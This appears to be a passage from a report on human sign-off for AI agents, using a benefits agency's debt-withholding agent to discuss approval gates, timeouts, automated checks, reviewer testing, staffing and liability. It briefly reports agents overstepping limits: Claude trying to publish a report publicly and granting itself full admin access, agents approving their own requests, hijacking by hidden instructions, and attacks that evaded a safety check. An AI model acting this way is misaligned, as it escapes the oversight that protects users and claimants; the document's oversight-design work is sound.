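The order of the material may matter as much as its content. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries of other customers' reviews influenced people most when they read the summaries before the reviews. When people had already read the reviews, a summary often didn't change their opinion at all. This is evidence for letting the official form a view before she sees the agent's recommendation, although choosing a product is very different from deciding about someone's income.

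Answering before seeing the AI's answer protects an official only if she has good reason to trust her own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an experiment in which people answered a question, rated their confidence and then saw the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers decided on it after collecting the data. It suggests that people use their confidence to decide when to accept the AI's answer. This helps if confident people are usually right, but an official who is confidently wrong will be harder to correct.

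*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several designs for a decision screen and found that asking people to reflect on their own confidence didn't substantially improve their judgement of when to follow the AI. Showing them the AI's confidence worked better, though they still tended to follow wrong advice. A benefits agency could do the same only if its agent's stated confidence is reliable, which the agency would have to test.

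Before showing the official the debt, the agency could ask her a narrower question, such as whether the two records belong to the same person. She can answer from the documents without repeating the whole calculation. In a hardship case, the agency could show her the claimant's rent and other costs and ask what monthly deduction would be reasonable before she sees the agent's €200. If she chooses €80, the difference is a reason to look again. If she had seen the €200 first, she might have settled on €150 without knowing why.

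At three minutes each, doing this for 200 withholdings a week would take ten hours. The agency might do it only for cases with a mismatch or signs of hardship, plus a few others chosen at random so that officials don't take being asked the question as a warning.

### A plan, one action or a batch

Most of the products that Wang and colleagues surveyed request approval for one command or tool call at a time. This kind of approval is the easiest to enforce because software can compare the call with the approved text character by character. Software can't check an action against a plan that way. For example, a plan to "recover debts from people who under-declared their earnings" doesn't specify whether a particular claimant under-declared.

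But reviewers can find different mistakes in a plan than in a single action, so a product may request approval of both. Devin, a coding agent, requests approval of its plan and later of the finished code. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code user who approves a plan can choose to approve each edit or leave the edits to an automated check. The benefits agency also needs both kinds of approval, one for its method of calculating debts and one for each withholding that requires a judgement.

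Batches save time at some risk. Suppose each of 50 proposals has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is then

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

If a single button approves a batch of 50 decisions, an official who finds one wrong decision has to approve it with the rest or hold up the 49 correct ones. LangChain's software can put all waiting calls into one request or open a separate request for each, and LangChain recommends separate requests for new agents. OpenAI's toolkit lets people answer some requests and leave others waiting.

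Showing similar cases together may still be worthwhile, as long as the official decides each one separately. If 30 of the 50 claimants worked for the same employer, the most likely explanation is an error in that employer's report. An official who saw the 30 files on different days would probably miss it.

A permission to "always allow" an action effectively approves a batch of actions that nobody has seen. Wang and colleagues found that this is the most common way of reducing prompts, and they object that each click widens what the agent may do while few products help users narrow it again. AWS would tie each standing approval to a specific command or resource, make it easy to revoke, and rule it out for the riskiest actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues' stricter software reuses an old decision only if the rules are the same, the new case matches the old one in every relevant respect, and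 the first reviewer's authority is still valid. It also writes a new record each time. Under that test, an agency might reuse an approval to resend a letter that the post office returned, but hardly ever an approval to withhold money, because two families' finances are almost never the same.

### Who may approve, and how many people

The person who wants an action should not be the one who approves it. If a caseworker starts the agent's search for overpayments, another official should decide whether to withhold payments, because the caseworker may have a target to meet or a suspicion to confirm. The gate can enforce this by identifying the approver from her login and checking that she did not start the task.

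The agent must not be able to answer its own approval request. By default, Anthropic's automated check blocks Claude from approving its own proposed code changes and from merging changes that no human has approved. A benefits agent that can operate an official's web browser may be able to click "approve" for her, so the approval page needs a login that the agent can't use, ideally on another device.

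With a personal agent, the user usually has to both request and approve actions. This is reasonable when she is buying shoes with her own money, but it does not protect other people, as the gym waiting list case showed. The software therefore needs firm rules against actions the user has no right to approve.

As with the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches, a second approver helps only if the two people judge separately. Suppose each official catches 30% of wrongful withholdings and mistakenly refuses 2% of correct ones. If either can stop a withholding and their mistakes are independent, together they catch

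1 − 0.7² = 51%

of the wrongful ones and refuse about 4% of the correct ones. To keep their judgements separate, the second official should not see the first one's answer. They could also look at different things, with one comparing the records and the other considering hardship.

A gate that requires two approvals must also check that they come from different people. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* does this by refusing a second approval from the same user. Requiring two approvers for a single €200 deduction would probably take more staff time than it is worth. The second person's time is better spent on a change to the formula that calculates every debt.

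### When nobody answers

A request for approval needs a deadline for the answer, in case the official is absent. The approval needs an expiry date, so that the agency doesn't act on an answer that was right when given but may now be wrong.

LangChain's software waits indefinitely for an answer unless the developer sets a limit. No deduction is made while a request waits, but an official who clears a backlog eight months later might approve one based on a family's old income. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for agents, an unanswered request expires after a set time, and the software blocks and logs the call, as it does after a refusal. AWS also suggests blocking the action as the usual fallback.

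Before a request expires, the software should look for another approver. Cloudflare's examples send a reminder after 4 hours, pass the request to a manager after 24 hours and set a limit of 7 days. The log should distinguish "no answer" from "refused". Otherwise, if staff are off sick for a week, the agency could think officials were rejecting the agent's work, and an engineer might adjust the agent to correct a fault it doesn't have.

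Treating silence as refusal protects the claimant here only because the proposed action would hurt her. If the agent finds that the agency has underpaid her by €2,400 and no official approves the payment, the same default leaves her without money she is owed. When delay would harm the claimant, the agency should instead keep passing the case upwards until somebody decides, or let the payment go through under a cap.

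Approvals should also expire quickly. Forty-eight hours is enough for the harness to change a payment instruction, and the claimant's circumstances are unlikely to change much in that time. A ten-minute limit would be safer in theory, but if the payment system runs only overnight, approvals would expire before they could be used and officials would have to approve the same cases again each morning. The deduction lasts a year, so the approval should also specify which changes would reopen the case, such as a new child or a lost job.

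### What agent products did in April 2026

Wang and colleagues examined the public documentation of 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen could ask for approval while the agent was working, 16 let people limit what the agent could reach, such as certain folders or websites, and 14 let people write rules for the agent. A system could count in all three groups. The survey relied on documentation, so it shows which features existed but not how many customers used them.

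Limiting what an agent can reach can make many approvals unnecessary. If a coding agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, it can run most commands without asking because a mistake there does little damage. According to the survey, Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. OpenAI's Codex similarly asks for approval when an action would reach outside the sandbox. The benefits agent could prepare its deductions in a copy of the payment database, where a mistake costs nobody any money, and ask only before it changes the real one.

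In the survey, none of the 21 products automatically compared each action with the user's request. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that companies had independently found people indispensable. That argument is much weaker now that Anthropic's automated check makes this kind of comparison and is the default in Claude Code on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. OpenAI's Codex also has an automatic review mode.

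Their other arguments don't depend on what companies sell. They argue that a model, however capable, has no access to preferences the user never expressed. They also argue that if hidden instructions can take over an agent, they might take over the model that checks it. Anthropic tries to prevent this by leaving the contents of files and web pages out of Claude Code's requests to its checking model, which include the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. That blocks the most direct route, though the agent's actions may already reflect the hidden instructions. The argument from unstated preferences is stronger, but it supports asking people about their aims more than asking them about every command.

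### An automated check before the person

Claude Code first applies fixed rules. Most file reads, and most edits within the project folder, then go ahead without review, and an automated check reviews nearly everything else. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either tries another approach or asks the user. Anthropic describes one case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user. In another case, Claude was told to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control.

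The check also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with attacks designed to evade it. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were more malicious than what an agent would normally do, so these rates don't measure how often the check fails in ordinary use.

If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves the action, the check resumes. If the check returns no decision, the software denies the action. In a session with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

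The two limits detect different problems. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If such mistakes were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million runs of three actions, so three blocks in a row nearly always have a common cause. Either the agent keeps trying something dangerous, or the check is missing a fact, such as which servers belong to the company. Anthropic considers missing information the usual cause, and a user can often supply it, so it makes sense to ask her. At the same error rate, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so reaching twenty sooner suggests a problem that comes and goes.

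The weakness of this fallback is that it sends suspicious actions to human reviewers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did in Anthropic's own experiment. Reviewers have some advantages here, because prompts are now rare and the interruption itself suggests that something is unusual. But they need to see why the check blocked the earlier attempts, or they may mistake the prompt for an ordinary one and let the agent continue.

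The benefits agency could use an automated check to return poor proposals to the agent before they reach an official. Where the law requires a human decision, the check could reduce the official's workload but couldn't approve anything for her. The agency would do better not to tell her that a proposal has passed, because she might then assume that its errors have already been found.

The agency would also need different limits. Unlike a coding session, a benefits agent may run all year and would eventually reach twenty blocks however well it worked, so the agency should watch the share of proposals blocked rather than the total. If the check blocks three withholdings in a row because the dates of birth don't match, the tax office may have changed the order of the day and month in its dates. The agency should then pause the agent and call an engineer rather than have officials go through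 the cases one at a time.

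## How can sign-off be tested, and what can replace it when it fails?

A well-built gate records who approved a withholding and what was on their screen, but not whether they considered the case. Organisations' own accounts of their oversight reveal little about this. In a survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of UK organisations that use AI said they check its output, and only 2% reported no oversight.

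How to test an approver depends on her role. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible roles. A person may correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected or carry responsibility. She may also slow the system down, help people use it, preserve a human job or only show that somebody did something. Policymakers rarely specify which role they intend, so nobody can tell whether adding the person worked. An agency that wants its officials to correct errors can at least measure how many they catch.

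### Planted errors

The most direct test is to mix wrong proposals in with real ones and count how many the approver refuses. American airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. TSA's *Threat Image Projection* describes how software adds images of guns and explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the method also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, because real weapons seldom appear.

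The UK regulator suggests something similar in ICO's *Human review*, a guide for organisations that use AI. It calls the method "mystery shopping" and has the organisation give reviewers deliberately misleading information. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want leading AI companies to plant flawed proposals for major decisions, such as releasing a model, and report how many their staff overrule. They found no published test of the people who review those companies' internal agents. (Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code used hired testers.)

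Suppose the benefits agency copies 50 old files, puts one error into each and mixes them into a month's work. The harness must block these withholdings even if the officials approve them, so that nobody loses money because of a test. The officials refuse 45 of the 50, a catch rate of 90%. Because 50 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 78% to 97%. If the agent makes 20 real errors a week, the officials may be missing anywhere from fewer than one to more than four of them.

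Smaller tests are much less precise. An official who catches four out of five planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The agency can use 50 planted cases to judge the gate as a whole, but five cases per official are too few to rank staff fairly.

Officials can also have a high average catch rate but miss many errors of one kind. Suppose they caught all 38 of the planted arithmetic errors but only seven of the 12 matches to the wrong person. Their overall rate would still be 90%, but it would be 58% for wrong matches, the kind of error that harmed the claimant with the €2,400 debt. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, so a test should include errors from earlier steps that leave the final calculation looking correct.

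Officials should also be tested on whether they notice missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. Every system missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had made by deleting a passage. Human officials may do better, and the agency could check by removing a claimant's reply from a few of the test files. It should also include some correct files, because otherwise an official could catch every error by refusing every file.

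Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Crude fakes would make this worse, since they are easier to spot. The results also have to reach someone who can act on them. The GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2016 that airports had not sent complete results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software.

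Planted errors can test officials only on questions that have a right answer, and a hardship case may not have one. The agency can test whether officials notice that a family is behind on its rent, but not whether they are right to think the family can live on €200 less a month.

### Refusals, time, disagreement and appeals

A low refusal rate doesn't by itself show whether an official is reviewing proposals properly, because even a perfect reviewer would refuse very few proposals from an accurate agent. A refusal rate that matches the agent's error rate isn't proof of review either. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, an official who refuses 10 at random will usually catch none of the errors.

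The rate is more informative if the agency knows how often the agent is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. This is true over a large enough number of cases. If 1% of proposals are wrong, 100 cases will contain no errors about 37% of the time, and even a perfect official would then refuse none of them. With 500 cases, that happens less than 1% of the time.

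Asking officials to refuse more often would be a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) points out that people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms. Green argues that if an agency trusts a system so little that it wants frequent overrides, it should improve the system or stop using it.

Time per case can expose rubber-stamping but can't prove that a review took place. Four seconds is too short to compare two sets of records, but an official who spends 15 minutes on a case may be on the phone for 12 of them. A log of the documents she opened is better evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts that each contained one wrong figure. The reviewer caught none of the errors when it could look up no sources, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may improve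 at a different rate, but they also have to open a record to spot a mismatch in it.

Average review times can also mislead. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs the successful candidates properly but rejects with a click everyone the software marked "red". The manager's average might look reasonable, so an organisation should measure review time separately for each outcome.

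Having two officials review the same files separately makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The second official found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the errors, her 15 imply a total of about 25. Together they found 23, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same kind of error.

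Disagreement over hardship is different, because both officials may have read the file carefully. But if one refuses half of the proposed deductions and the other refuses none, a claimant's income depends on which official reviews her file, and the agency needs clearer rules or better training.

Successful appeals reveal real errors that an official approved. A lack of appeals is only weak evidence that no errors were made, because many people never object. The agency should record why each appeal succeeded, to show whether the official could have caught the error. She could have if the claimant won with payslips that were already on her screen, but not if the agency had never seen them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends a similar record for AI companies, showing whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work and whether any defect was found during the review, afterwards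 or once the work was in use.

### Fifteen reviewers or three

Officials can't do well on any of these measures without enough time. Suppose 400 cases a day need approval and a proper review takes 15 minutes. The work comes to

400 × 15 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

a day. At seven hours of reviewing each, the agency needs 100 ÷ 7 ≈ 14.3 people, so it needs 15. They have only five hours to spare between them, and if one is ill, the others fall two hours short. If a sixth of the staff are usually on leave, ill or in training, the agency has to employ 18.

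Three reviewers give the agency 21 hours of review time a day. If they must clear all 400 daily cases, each case gets just over three minutes. If they spend the full 15 minutes on each, they finish 84 and leave 316, so 6,320 cases are waiting after 20 working days. The claimants keep their money while they wait, but a manager who sees 6,320 uncollected debts will be tempted to set a daily target.

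At the earlier price of €15 a review, examining all 400 cases costs €6,000 a day. If each case concerns a debt of €2,400, the agency is claiming €960,000. An agency that says it can't afford 15 reviewers is refusing to spend about 0.6% of the money it is claiming.

The three reviewers could instead choose which cases to read. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants overseeing an AI that graded tests first tried to regrade every test. They later proposed concentrating on critical cases, such as students who might have failed because the AI gave them too few points. If the benefits agency only wants to catch errors, its officials could start with the files where names or dates of birth don't match. But if the law requires an official to decide every case, the agency has to limit its agent to 84 proposals a day.

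### Who takes the blame?

Suppose a manager tells the three officials to clear all 400 daily cases anyway, about 133 each. If 1% of the proposals are wrong and an official catches 30% of the errors, she approves nearly one wrongful withholding a day, or about 200 a year, and her name will be on the file when one of those families loses its home.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. One of its examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which misled them. They thought there was too much water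 and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored a recurring fault, and designers had left out the display for the cooling water.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the blame, since police had found that a television show was streaming on her phone. But Uber had assigned one person to watch an automated car for hours, and had disabled the car's original emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

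Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and disciplined the detective, although the chief had also admitted that the facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time.

The deploying institution should be liable for a wrongful withholding even when an official approved it, because the institution chose the agent, the number of reviewers and what they see, and it may profit from the errors. In Michigan, the unemployment agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million after its automated system began finding fraud, according to Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. An agency that had to repay every wrongful penalty and add compensation would have a good reason to hire another reviewer.

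The supplier may be at fault too. Charlotte Tschider argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that contracts often limit the liability of companies that make AI products, and she proposes shifting liability from the human in the loop to people outside the loop. If the agency compensates the claimant first, she doesn't have to find out who made the mistake, and the agency can pursue its supplier unless it has given up that right by contract.

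A drawback of institutional liability is that an official who faces no consequences has less reason to read the file. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person may still legitimately be responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An official who approved in four seconds, despite having 15 minutes and both records, has failed at her job, and the agency can discipline her. But if she was given only three minutes a case, she did not have enough time, and her managers should answer for the result.

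### Making the agency prove its case first

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful human involvement. None requires an agency to test beforehand whether people can oversee the algorithm. Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies depend on, and that the promise of oversight makes poor systems look safe to adopt. An agency can then promote its algorithm as more accurate than its staff, but blame the staff when they fail to correct it.

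Green proposes requiring an agency to justify a system in two stages before using it. First, the agency would show in writing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that people work well with it. The evidence would come from experiments, ideally with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who will use the system. Second, the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

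The first stage could have stopped Michigan's system. The state later reversed 85% of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone, so a trial on just 20 closed cases would probably have produced about 17 false accusations. The second stage is less dependable because few voters receive unemployment benefits at any one time, and a council may approve a harsh system for people most of its voters distrust.

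Green's evidence doesn't justify giving up on approvers everywhere. Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores when they were wrong, and a gate that catches 30% of errors may be worth having. But Green is right that the agency should have to prove its gate works. If it tells claimants that an official protects them, it should be able to state what share of errors that official catches.

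### What can replace sign-off?

Crootof and colleagues point out that other measures may serve the same goals as a human in the loop, sometimes at lower cost. For example, audits can correct errors, and a right to contest decisions can protect dignity. The table compares five replacements for case-by-case approval.

| Replacement | Errors it can correct | Does a person decide each case? | What is lost |
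|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a person | Those that the claimant notices and contests | Only if she appeals | Protection before the harm, and for people who don't appeal |
| Sampling and audit | Faults that recur | No | Protection against most one-off errors |
| Human approval of the rules in advance | Errors in the rules | No, though people settle the outcome if the rules leave no discretion | Attention to the individual file |
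| Second automated check | Those that the two systems don't share | No | A person who considered the case |
| Not deploying the agent | The agent's own errors | Yes, if officials have enough time | Speed, and accuracy where the agent is better |

Huq warns in Psyche that letting people appeal to a human can add errors. Suppose 20 wrongly accused claimants and 500 who do owe money appeal. If officials correct 16 of the wrongful accusations but wrongly clear 50 of the people who owe money, there are 34 more errors than before. The 16 corrections may prevent more harm than the 50 new errors cause, but Huq also expects wealthier and better-informed people to appeal more often. Among exam candidates, they could win higher grades that they didn't earn. Huq would rather give people a right to complain that the whole system works badly, and enforce it through mandatory audits or an ombudsman.

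An auditor who reads 20 random files a day out of 400 sees only 5% of the errors, but has time to find the cause of each one. If a change in the tax office's data corrupts one case in 20, the first day's sample has a 64% chance of including a corrupted case, and the first three days' samples together have a 95% chance. An error that affects one case in 1,000 would take 50 days on average to appear in a sample. Finding an error helps past claimants only if the agency then searches for everyone affected and repays them.

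*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes setting rules in advance through an "action envelope", the set of actions that an accountable person allows a system to take alone. These actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and anything outside the envelope needs approval first. On this view, people must own the rules, answer for the system and be able to stop it, but they needn't approve each action. This works well for blocking a suspicious internet connection for an hour, and a benefits agency could use the same method to collect small debts under a strict cap.

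**A second automated check.** As with a second human approver, a second system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. Combining different systems can therefore catch many more errors, but it would also add up their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. A fixed rule that compares dates of birth doesn't share a model's blind spots, but it catches only the errors its author thought to check for.

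A human check can turn into an automated one. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to grade AI answers.

Not deploying the agent leaves every decision to officials, who may make more mistakes than the agent would. It is the right choice if the agent is unreliable and tests show that officials don't catch its errors. An agency can also reject only part of a system, for example by letting software find underpayments while officials look for debts themselves.

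An agency that only wants to correct errors could combine several of these. A second automated check would stop some errors before any money moves, claimants could contest others, and audits would find recurring faults. Together they would probably protect claimants better than three officials with three minutes per case, though the agency should test that with the same planted errors.

This combination doesn't preserve human authorship where the rules leave room for judgement, as they do in hardship cases. For those cases, the agency needs officials with enough time to decide, whether or not an agent prepares the file. Three reviewers can decide 84 such cases a day. If there are 120, the agency must hire two more reviewers or leave the other 36 families' payments unchanged until someone can read their files.
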